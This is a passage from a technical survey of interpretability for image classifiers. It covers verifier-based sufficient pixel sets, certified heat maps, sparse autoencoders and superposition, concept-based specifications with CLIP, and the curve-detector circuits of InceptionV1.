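With four binary pixels, a person can check all 16 images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels that vary continuously, so nobody can list all the alternatives. A neural network verifier covers them in a single query. It fixes the pixels in $S$, lets the others vary, and checks whether any resulting input gives another class a higher logit than the predicted one. If no such input exists, $S$ is sufficient. Otherwise, the verifier can return one as a counterexample.

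For networks built from ReLUs, a solver can answer the query exactly. Suppose only one pixel $x$ is free, between 0 and 1, and the network has two hidden units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)$. Suppose also that the predicted class leads its rival by $0.6 - h_1 - h_2$. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the solver assumes one of these for each ReLU, the lead is a linear function of $x$ and easy to minimise. The lead is $1.1 - x$ for $x$ above 0.5 and $0.1 + x$ for $x$ below 0.5. It is at least 0.1 in both cases, so the class cannot change. A network with $k$ ReLUs can have up to $2^k$ such cases. Solvers rule out many of them early, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with $k$.

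A faster method carries ranges through the network without splitting into cases. Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 0.5, so the lead lies between −0.4 and 0.6. Because this range includes negative numbers, the method returns "unknown", even though the class is safe. The −0.4 comes from combining the highest value of $h_1$ with the highest value of $h_2$, which no single value of $x$ can produce. The true range always lies inside the computed one, so a computed range that stays above zero is still a proof. More careful methods, such as DeepPoly, track how units depend on earlier ones and get tighter ranges, but they too may return "unknown".

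### Freeing one pixel at a time

A verifier can check a proposed set of pixels, but a separate procedure has to find one. The usual procedure is greedy. It starts with every pixel fixed and goes through them in some order. At each pixel, it uses the verifier to check whether the class could change if that pixel varied together with all the pixels already freed. If the verifier proves that the class cannot change, the pixel is freed permanently. Otherwise it stays fixed.

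In the four-pixel example, the procedure takes the pixels in order. It keeps $x_1$, frees $x_2$ and $x_3$, and then has to keep $x_4$, because changing $x_2$ and $x_4$ together can flip the class. The result is $\{x_1, x_4\}$. If $x_4$ comes before $x_2$, the result is $\{x_1, x_2\}$.

One pass over the pixels yields a minimal set if the verifier always gives a definite answer. A pixel stays fixed because freeing it along with the pixels already freed could flip the decision, and freeing more pixels later cannot rule out that flip. If the verifier returns "unknown", the procedure keeps the pixel fixed, so the final set is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels.

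A minimal set need not be the smallest one. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when $x_1$ is on or when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both on, and the input has all three on. A procedure that starts by freeing $x_1$ ends with $\{x_2, x_3\}$, although $\{x_1\}$ would have been enough. Finding the smallest set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so most methods look only for a minimal one.

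Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, avoid this computation for networks that compute a separate score for each input and add the scores up. The four-pixel classifier has this form. Its total for the image is 3 and the threshold is 2, so changes to the free pixels may lower the total by at most 1. Changing $x_3$ does not lower it, changing $x_2$ or $x_4$ lowers it by 1, and changing $x_1$ lowers it by 2. Freeing pixels in that order until the limit is reached leaves a smallest sufficient set of fixed pixels. Once a program has sorted the inputs this way, it can find the cut-off with a number of queries that grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. Ordinary convolutional networks do not have this additive form, because each ReLU acts on a sum over several pixels.

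### Set sizes and run times on image classifiers

Early work on provable explanations handled only tiny networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units that told two digits apart. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, applied the greedy procedure to somewhat larger image classifiers, using the Marabou verifier. They let each free pixel change by at most a fixed amount $\epsilon$. To order the pixels, their program first changes each one on its own and records how much the network's confidence in the class changes. It then tries to free the pixels that affected the confidence least, before moving on to the others.

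The MNIST network had two hidden layers of ten units each and an accuracy of about 92 per cent. With $\epsilon$ at 5 per cent of the brightness range, the average sufficient set had 181 of the 784 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. Checking the pixels in random order took slightly less time but gave sets of 294 pixels on average. The traffic sign network was a small convolutional network trained on the ten most common GTSRB classes. With $\epsilon$ at 0.5 per cent, the average set had 357 of 1,024 pixels and took about 14 minutes.

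Wu and colleagues also measured the effect of "unknown" answers. On MNIST, replacing the exact solver with DeepPoly cut the time to 106 seconds but raised the average set to 331 pixels. On the traffic signs, the two methods gave similar set sizes and times, because the quick bounds were usually enough with such a small $\epsilon$. The bounds also made it possible to analyze larger networks. One explanation for a GTSRB network with about 106,000 ReLUs took nearly two and a half hours.

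The sets on MNIST included many black background pixels as well as pixels on the strokes of the digit, which a person might not expect. For a handwritten "1", some of the kept pixels ruled out an "8" and others ruled out a "5" or a "2", since white marks in those places could produce another digit. A heat map that multiplies gradient by input would miss these background pixels. Each kept pixel also comes with its own counterexample, an altered image that the network puts in a different class, so the user gets a reason for every pixel in the set without extra computation.

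*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced a successor, VeriX+, which finds smaller sets in less time. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) instead made the network smaller. Their method removes groups of hidden units that behave alike and adds to the next layer an interval wide enough to cover anything those units could have contributed. The reduced network outputs a range for each class, which always contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, the set is sufficient for the reduced network and hence for the original.

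If the check fails on the reduced network, the original network may still pass, because merging units can itself make the score ranges overlap. The program therefore runs the reduced network's counterexample through the original network. If the original also changes its answer, the pixel has to stay fixed. If not, the program restores some of the merged units and tries again. The reduced network starts with 10 per cent of the units, and each retry adds another 10 per cent. In a simplified three-pixel example, fixing the third pixel is enough to guarantee the original network's decision. With all three hidden units merged, the losing class scores from 4 to 28 and the winning class from 17 to 59, so the ranges overlap and the check fails. With only two units merged, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, and the check succeeds.

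The table compares this method with the standard greedy procedure, which runs every query on the full network. The set sizes are averages at the time limit, counting any unprocessed pixels as fixed. The running times are averages over 100 images, with no time limit.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Allowed change per pixel | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
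| Time limit | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Set size at the limit, standard | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Set size at the limit, with merging | 204 | 308 | 231 |
| Time to finish, standard | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Time to finish, with merging | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |

Merging saves between about a third and just over half of the time. Given enough time, both procedures arrive at the same set, so merging gives smaller sets at the time limit only because it is faster. The results still vary widely between images; for the traffic signs, the standard deviation of the set size with merging was 234 pixels, slightly more than the mean. A set is guaranteed to be minimal only if the verifier settles every query on the full network. The MNIST and GTSRB networks use sigmoids, which cannot be solved exactly by splitting them into linear cases. Some of their sets may therefore contain unnecessary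 pixels, but they are still sufficient for the decision.

Bassan and colleagues ran Anchors, which picks pixels by sampling, on the same networks. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but the pixels it picked were sufficient for only 25 per cent of the MNIST images, 17 per cent of the traffic signs and 3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. A verifier cannot miss the few images that break an explanation, as sampling easily can. But verification took nearly three hours per traffic sign, on a network that classifies signs with 84.8 per cent accuracy. In early 2026, Bassan's group still described provable methods as limited to relatively small models.

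### Certificates for heat maps

None of these experiments used ImageNet. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) does provide guarantees for classifiers of that size, including a 152-layer residual network and a vision transformer, but they cover heat maps of pixel relevance, not which pixels suffice for a decision. An invisible change to an image can change its heat map drastically even when the predicted class stays the same. A certified pixel reliably stays among the most relevant pixels, or reliably stays out of them.

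The method adds random noise to the image 100 times and computes a heat map for each noisy copy. In each map it marks the top $K$ per cent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. If a statistical test shows that a pixel gets the same mark with a probability above $\tau$, the pixel receives a certificate, and otherwise the method abstains. The certificate covers every change to the image whose total size, measured as Euclidean distance, is below

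$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that a small shift of the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so a mark with a probability above $\tau$ cannot drop below one half within that distance. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is 0.10. That allows a change of 0.10 to one of the 150,528 numbers in the image, or of about 0.00026 to all of them. The guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence and applies to the smoothed map, not to the original one.

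Anani and colleagues tested 12 heat map methods on five networks, using 100 ImageNet images. When computed at the pixels, the maps from the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients received almost no certificates. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the class score responds, while LRP passes the score back through the layers by fixed rules. Deleting the pixels certified as most important in these two methods' maps also caused the steepest falls in the network's confidence.

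However, stability alone is weak evidence that a map highlights pixels relevant to the class. At the last convolutional layer of a small residual network, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation received many certificates because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. When the researchers combined four images of different classes into one picture, these maps picked out the right image no better than chance. A certified pixel can therefore be irrelevant to the class, whereas a sufficient set always comes with a proof about the class itself.

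### Allowed changes and inner workings

How useful a proof of sufficiency is depends largely on which changes it allows. Wu and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ for one handwritten "0". At 1 per cent, no pixel had to stay fixed, as with the toy edge detector under small changes. At 100 per cent, the free pixels could take any brightness, and most of the images the proof covered were speckle that nobody would show to a digit reader. Limiting each pixel to a small range still allows noise patterns that no camera would produce, and it excludes ordinary variation. For example, moving a road sign one pixel to the left changes the pixels along its edge by far more than 5 per cent.

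Some of the ranges in these experiments are also very narrow. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, so on a scale from 0 to 1 neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart. The allowed change of 0.001 for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of that step, so the proof covers no image that such a file could store except the original. Bassan and colleagues chose this value because the network was not very robust. VeriX allowed a change of 0.5 per cent for traffic signs, which is about one level.

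Comparisons between methods are also misleading when the methods allow different changes to the image. Wu and colleagues report that only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations on MNIST survived 1,000 attempts to break each one, whereas VeriX guarantees that all of its explanations hold. But they attacked Anchors by replacing the background with parts of other images, a much larger change than the 5 per cent change that VeriX guards against. The test of Anchors in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* is more informative, since it found most of the explanations insufficient on networks where the provable method succeeded every time.

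Even with a well-chosen range, a sufficient set does not show how the network reaches its decision. A second classifier could store the correct answers for all 16 four-pixel images in a table and look each one up. It would have exactly the same sufficient and flipping sets as the classifier that computes $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_4$, because both definitions refer only to inputs and predicted classes. Similarly, if a network recognises a cow partly by the grass, a proof can establish that certain grass pixels have to stay as they are, but not whether the network responded to their colour, their texture or the edge where they meet the cow. To find that out, researchers have to examine the activations between the pixels and the logits.

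## What counts as a feature inside a classifier

Fel (2024) found in *Sparks of Explainability* that heat maps helped people spot a network's biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. This may be because heat maps mark places in the image, not the features the network represents there. Researchers use the word "feature" in at least three ways, which can give different lists of features for the same classifier.

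### Three definitions and two hard cases

By the simplest definition, a feature is a unit that responds to something people have a word for, such as fur or wheels. By a broader definition, it is a direction in activation space. The activations of a layer with $n$ units form an $n$-dimensional vector, and a direction assigns a fixed weight to each unit. The feature's strength in an image is the weighted sum of the activations, and a single unit is the special case in which all the other weights are zero. By a third definition, a feature is any property the network uses, whether or not people have a word for it. A network uses a property if changing its internal representation of that property changes the output.

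Suppose a unit fires for both cat faces and car fronts. If a feature is a unit that matches one human concept, we have to discard this unit or invent the concept "cat face or car front". If a feature is a direction, we can find two features here, each giving some weight to this unit and some to others. If a feature is whatever the network uses, the answer depends on the later layers. The network uses two properties if those layers combine this unit with others that distinguish cats from cars. It also uses the combined property if a later unit takes input from this one alone.

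Suppose the fine grain of an animal's fur predicts its species in the training photographs, while people go by the shape of the head. Checking units against a list of familiar concepts won't find this texture, because it isn't on the list. A direction can represent it, but even a layer with two units has infinitely many directions, most of them of no interest. Asking what the network uses gives the clearest answer, but someone has to find the texture's direction before they can change the activations along it and see whether the species score changes.

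### How well people can read single units

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether single units are easier to interpret in larger networks, as they might be because larger networks have more units to share the features among. The test covered 767 units from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images.

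For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then had to say which of two further images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

People answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network when shown real photographs as examples. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were harder to interpret. The networks' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, but the units of the more accurate networks were not easier to interpret.

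Even 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images were the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two networks with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activations, people were much worse at predicting the units' responses.

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for features only in single units. Participants scored above chance, which suggests that this approach has some merit. But if the networks represent features as directions across many units, people would struggle with single units in large and small networks alike. The results therefore don't show that larger networks are harder to understand by other methods. The study also left out the largest vision model of the time, whose weights were not public.

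### Pictures that maximise a unit

Researchers also study units through feature visualisation, which starts from an image of random noise and changes the pixels by gradient ascent, the reverse of gradient descent, until the unit's activation is very high. If the result looks like feathers, the researcher concludes that the unit detects feathers. In the study of 767 units, these synthetic images helped people less than real photographs did, and people using them performed close to chance on the harder test images.

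A clear visualisation can also be wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a few units to InceptionV1 that respond differently to synthetic images and photographs. They could then make the last layer's visualisations show unrelated classes or the Mona Lisa, while the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a different network produce nearly identical visualisations, with no loss of accuracy. A developer could therefore mislead an outside auditor who relied on such visualisations.

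Most developers have no reason to tamper with their networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They made a visualisation for each class and compared the activations it caused with those caused by photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, so the activations for a synthetic cat were no more like those for photographs of cats than those for photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third of the network. The visualisations therefore reach a high class score largely through different intermediate activations from those that real images cause.

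Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can infer from such pictures. Suppose a visualisation reveals the inputs at which a unit reaches its minimum and maximum, along with the two values. Consider two units with one input $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(10x - 9), \qquad g(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 10x).$$

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so they can have identical visualisations. Yet at $x = 0.5$ the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. According to the theorem, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the visualisations can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum. A better guarantee requires strong assumptions, such as that the unit is a linear function of a single input.

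The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a particular visualisation may still be informative. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as real images. They add that real images can mislead too.

### Three features in two units

A common hypothesis about units that respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Take a layer with two units, whose activations may be negative, and three features: cat faces, car fronts and flower petals. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so the three features have to interfere with one another. Spacing them 120 degrees apart spreads the interference evenly:

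$$d_{\text{cat}} = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_{\text{car}} = \left(\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_{\text{petal}} = (-1, 0).$$

Each vector has length 1, and the dot product of any two is $\cos 120^\circ = -\tfrac12$. The first unit outputs ½ for both a cat face and a car front, so its output alone cannot distinguish them. A later layer can distinguish them by taking the dot product of the activations with each of the three directions.

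| In the image | Activations | Cat score | Car score | Petal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat face and car front | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only a cat face is present, a ReLU sets the two negative scores to zero and leaves the correct answer. When a car front appears as well, both scores drop to half their proper value. When all three features are present, the activations cancel and the layer outputs zero for all three. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. A typical photograph contains very few of the things an ImageNet classifier can distinguish, so a network may gain more from representing extra features than it loses to interference.

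### Recovering the directions

Researchers see only the activations and have to infer the features from them. The activations (1, 0) could come from a cat face and a car front, each at strength 1. They could also come from the same two features, each at strength 2, plus petals at strength 1, because $2d_{\text{cat}} + 2d_{\text{car}} + d_{\text{petal}}$ is also (1, 0). In a real network, researchers don't know the directions either.

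A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a set of directions, called a dictionary, from the activations of a trained classifier. It assumes that few features are active at once. For an activation vector $x$, it computes feature strengths $f_i(x)$ and uses them to rebuild the vector:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + c), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts $W$, $c$, $b$ and the directions $d_i$ to minimise

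$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises the total strength of the features. In the example, both explanations of (1, 0) rebuild it exactly, but the penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first and $5\lambda$ for the second, so the first has the lower loss. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ prevents training from reducing the penalty just by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

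No formula gives the correct value of $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the two terms. If $\lambda$ is too small, the autoencoder may keep unrelated features mixed together, and if $\lambda$ is too large, the autoencoder drops weak features. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. For example, when a cat face with strength 1 is the only feature present, the loss for an estimated strength $f$ is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. The TopK version avoids this penalty by keeping only the $K$ strongest features for each input.

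Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of that network. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as its layer had units, and was trained on five billion activations from ImageNet photographs. To interpret a feature, Gorton looked at the images that activated it most and at images from ten levels of its activation. This avoids some weaknesses of the human study, where people saw only extreme examples.

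Earlier researchers could not categorise one unit, which the autoencoders split into detectors for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and striped patterns. The autoencoders split another unit, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. They also found detectors for curves at angles that no single unit covered.

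Another unit responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features but also kept a feature for both curves together. Gorton suspected that this double-curve feature was a fault of the method and trained two more autoencoders with larger $\lambda$. The double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

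Gorton describes these results as examples and does not claim to have tested the method systematically. Some layers of InceptionV1 have parallel branches with different filter sizes, and Gorton first trained autoencoders on one branch at a time, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. Later autoencoders covering whole layers showed that many features were spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the branch with 5 by 5 filters had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. The single-branch autoencoders could therefore have missed features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports superposition across layers, so autoencoders trained on one whole layer may miss features too.

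### Different dictionaries from the same network

If a dictionary lists the features that are really in a network, training the autoencoder again should produce much the same list. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Archetypal SAE* on several large vision models, training each autoencoder four times on the same data and changing only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries, they paired the directions so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs was as high as possible, and used that average as the measure. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

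For DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without class labels, the average for TopK autoencoders was only 0.54. Fel and colleagues take this to mean that roughly half the features reappear in a new run and the rest are replaced. The average would also be 0.54 if every direction had turned by about 57 degrees. Either way, the list of features a researcher gets from training one autoencoder depends partly on the random seed.

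Their remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, requires each direction to be close to a weighted average of real activations:

$$d_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, c_j + \Lambda_i, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1.$$

The 32,000 vectors $c_j$ are typical activations, the centres of clusters in the data, and $\Lambda_i$ is a small, bounded correction. An ordinary autoencoder may learn any of many directions far from anything the network produces. With the new constraint, the average similarity between runs rose to 0.93, and the dictionary still accounted for 89.3 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89.5 per cent for the TopK version.

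The constraint itself partly explains the greater stability, since runs with fewer directions to choose from can differ less. Fel and colleagues therefore also checked the dictionaries against directions they knew to be relevant, the weight vectors that a classifier's last layer uses to compute the logit for each class. They matched each of these vectors with the closest feature in a dictionary of 32,000. For a residual network, the average match rose from 0.31 with TopK to 0.62 with their method, and for a vision transformer from 0.29 to 0.50. This is a clear improvement, but a match of 0.50 is still far from recovering the directions.

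Another test used collages of four objects each to check whether a dictionary had a separate feature for every object. Accuracy on DINOv2 rose from 81 to 94 per cent. The gain is larger than it looks, because each object is absent from most collages. If the objects appear equally often, always answering "absent" would score between 56 and 80 per cent, depending on how many objects are in the set.

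The dictionary for DINOv2 also contained features few people would have thought to look for, such as one that responded to the shadows of dogs and another that responded to barbers but not their clients. Fel and colleagues suggest that the network might use shadows to judge depth, but they don't test this. A stable direction with an interesting pattern of responses is a good candidate for a feature the network uses, but only an intervention on the network can confirm that the network uses it.

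### Requirements about things that have no pixel definition

Uncertainty about features also limits what anyone can prove about a classifier. The proofs of sufficient pixel sets concern exact conditions, such as a 5 per cent change in brightness. A user would rather have a proof that the classifier labels every picture of a dog as "dog". Stating this exactly would require a formula that determines which grids of numbers show a dog, and that formula would itself be a perfect dog classifier. This difficulty, called the specification problem, would remain even if verifiers were fast enough for the largest networks.

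One response is to state the requirement in terms of concepts and look for those concepts in the activations. In *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, Schwalbe (2022) uses an example rule for automated driving, "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". A network that detects pedestrians has no output for "eye", so Schwalbe trains a linear model to detect eyes from one layer's activations, using a few labelled images. A program then uses fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, to score how well the network's output fits the rule. In experiments, the scores exposed a substantial number of errors. The method assumes that a linear model can find the concept in the activations and that the labelled images represent it well.

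Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoid labelling images for each concept by using CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP turns images and text into vectors in the same space, so that a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The average vector of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" serves as the direction for "metallic". The researchers can then write requirements such as

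$$\text{predict}(\text{truck}) \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears},$$

which means that whenever the classifier outputs "truck", the image matches "wheels" more closely than "ears".

They applied this to a residual network that sorts photographs into ten classes with 96.7 per cent accuracy. For each class, they used existing labels to decide which of 18 concepts were relevant, and paired every relevant concept with every irrelevant one. This gave 522 requirements, 72 of them for trucks. Because the classifier's activations and CLIP's vectors are in different spaces, they also fitted a map $z = Mw + d$ from the classifier's last 512 activations $w$ to a CLIP vector $z$.

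To check the truck requirement, a solver searches for activations that make the classifier output "truck" and also satisfy

$$z \cdot q_{\text{ears}} > z \cdot q_{\text{wheels}},$$

where the vectors $q$ have length 1 and give the directions of the two concepts. If no such activations exist in the chosen region, the requirement holds there. Since the classifier's last layer and the translation are both linear, the solver needs at most a few seconds. It is this fast because the proof starts from the last activations and skips the convolutional layers that produced them.

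Choosing the region is the hard part. Mangal and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value of each activation over the images classified as trucks, and included every combination of values within those ranges. If one truck gives the activations (0, 1) and another gives (1, 0), this region also contains (1, 1), which perhaps no image produces. With 512 activations, there are far more such combinations. The solver found violations in these regions, and the violations were smaller when the researchers used only correctly classified images or divided the trucks into subgroups. Every requirement held in three of the regions for trucks and cars, but each of those regions contained only a single point.

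Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, and attribute many violations to unrealistic activations in the region. One alternative is to check each image as it arrives. This requires no region, but it gives no guarantee in advance. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) studies the use of vision-language models for such checks.

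The proofs also rely on CLIP's directions matching what people mean by the words. For trucks, most of the expected relations held on test images, but those involving "text" often failed. *If CLIP Could Talk* (2024) finds that vision-language models differ in which attributes matter most in their representations of similar concepts, so the same requirement could hold with one model and fail with another. The translation also loses information, accounting for only about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's vectors.

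Even if all these assumptions held, the truck requirement would show only that the output "truck" occurs together with a closer match to wheels than to ears. A classifier that recognised trucks by the road beneath them could also satisfy it if its activations for trucks matched wheels more closely than ears in CLIP's space.

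## Circuits found by inspection and ablation

Researchers have to follow a classifier's computation from one layer to the next to find out whether it recognises trucks by their wheels or by the road beneath them. The part they follow is a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections claimed to produce a given behaviour, such as one unit's response to curves or the whole network's recognition of zebras. Testing that claim is harder than picking out a subset. Researchers test it by reading the weights and by ablation, which means removing parts of the network and measuring what changes.

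### Networks as objects of natural science

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying single units and weights much as biologists study cells. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in activation space. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, which they call universality, is that similar features and circuits form in networks trained on different tasks.

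At the time, some researchers wanted to judge explanations of a network by a benchmark, and others by studying whether they helped users. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, under which a claim about a network has to be falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change, and for a very small circuit the prediction can be derived mathematically. Such tests resemble the simple experiments that Rahimi and Recht had asked for in 2017. However, a claim about a dozen units covers very little of what a classifier does. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about the whole network down into claims about circuits.

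One example is a circuit in InceptionV1 that spans four layers and detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, rather than detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later units respond to heads facing either way.

Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, divides the work into understanding the units and then understanding the weights between them. The second step depends on the first, so units that respond to several unrelated things are a serious obstacle. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. In InceptionV1, for example, a middle layer contains a car detector that responds to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, a case of superposition.

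Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for universality was anecdotal. They had seen both curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. But similar responses don't prove that two networks have the same feature, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will often fire on the same photographs. Finding the same pattern of weights between the same features in several networks would be stronger evidence.

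### Ten units that detect curves

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined ten curve-detecting units in one early layer of InceptionV1. They chose curves because most researchers accept that networks detect edges, while many doubt that single units detect ears or faces, and curves lie between the two. Curves are also easy to draw, so the team could make as many test images as they needed.

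Feature visualisation produced curves for every unit, even when the researchers pushed it to produce varied images. Geirhos and colleagues later showed that such pictures can mislead, so the claim that these units detect curves depends more on how they respond to other images. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly one of the units had responded to them. He labelled each patch as a curve in the unit's preferred orientation, an imperfect curve, a curve in a very different orientation, or something unrelated. Almost all of the strongest responses were to curves.

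However, the unit fired in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and most of the patches that Cammarata would have called curves produced a weak response or none. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's average output. The researchers attribute much of the rest to labelling errors, because many patches labelled "unrelated" turned out to contain faint curves. They found those curves after seeing that the unit had fired, so this is weaker evidence than the blind labels.

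Rotating a photograph gave a clearer result. As a curve turned away from one unit's preferred angle, that unit's response faded and the next unit's grew. Together the ten units covered most angles, and Gorton later found detectors for the rest.

The researchers also drew their own curves, some of which raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. A curve's colour and whether it was filled in made little difference. Sharp corners produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners into arcs. The units are selective but also fragile, since barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

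### Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit

These experiments show what the units respond to but not how they compute the response. Weights can combine line segments into a curve. Suppose an arch consists of a rising line on the left, a flat line in the middle and a falling line on the right, and an earlier layer has a detector for each kind of line at each position. The arch detector has a weight of +1 for each of the three correct segments, a weight of −1 for a falling line on the left or a rising line on the right, and a bias of −2. An arch produces 3 − 2 = 1, so the unit fires. A straight flat line produces 1 − 2 = −1, and a valley produces −1 + 1 − 1 − 2 = −3. The ReLU turns both negative values into zero. Swapping the signs of the outer weights makes a valley detector.

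The weights in InceptionV1 follow a similar pattern. Olah and colleagues found that the curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. A five-by-five grid of weights links each of these simpler detectors to each later curve detector. When the two respond most to the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later unit responds to a matching piece of curve at every point. When they respond most to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern rotates with the curve detector's orientation, so understanding one detector explains most of how the other nine work. The researchers did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

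Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then tested this account by building their own curve detectors. They set the weights by hand to implement the algorithm they had read from the network, without copying the network's weights. The handmade circuit has around 50,000 parameters, and its units respond to drawn curves across a range of radii and angles much as InceptionV1's units do. They cope less well with changes in colour and texture. The similar responses to drawn curves also don't show how much of the classifier's accuracy would remain if the handmade units replaced the trained ones.

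Rebuilding a circuit is the strongest kind of informal evidence because a wrong explanation is likely to fail the test. Someone can plausibly claim that a unit detects curves without knowing how it does so. To set its weights by hand, they have to decide how strongly each line segment counts, what inhibits the unit and where it starts to fire. If the explanation leaves out something essential, the handmade unit will respond to the wrong shapes. The other experiments also support the rebuilt circuit, since each could have had a different result and all of them pointed to curves.

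The evidence is still informal because nobody has proved how much the two sets of units can differ on an untested image. It was also slow to produce, as Cammarata and colleagues spent months on the curve detectors, which they had expected to understand in a week.

### Letting a program find the circuit

Automated discovery replaces most of this manual work with a search. The researcher chooses images that define the behaviour, such as photographs that the classifier correctly labels "zebra", and decides what counts as a component, such as a unit, a filter or a connection. A program then scores each component by how much the behaviour depends on it, and either removes the low-scoring components or replaces their activations (called patching). It then runs the altered network and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

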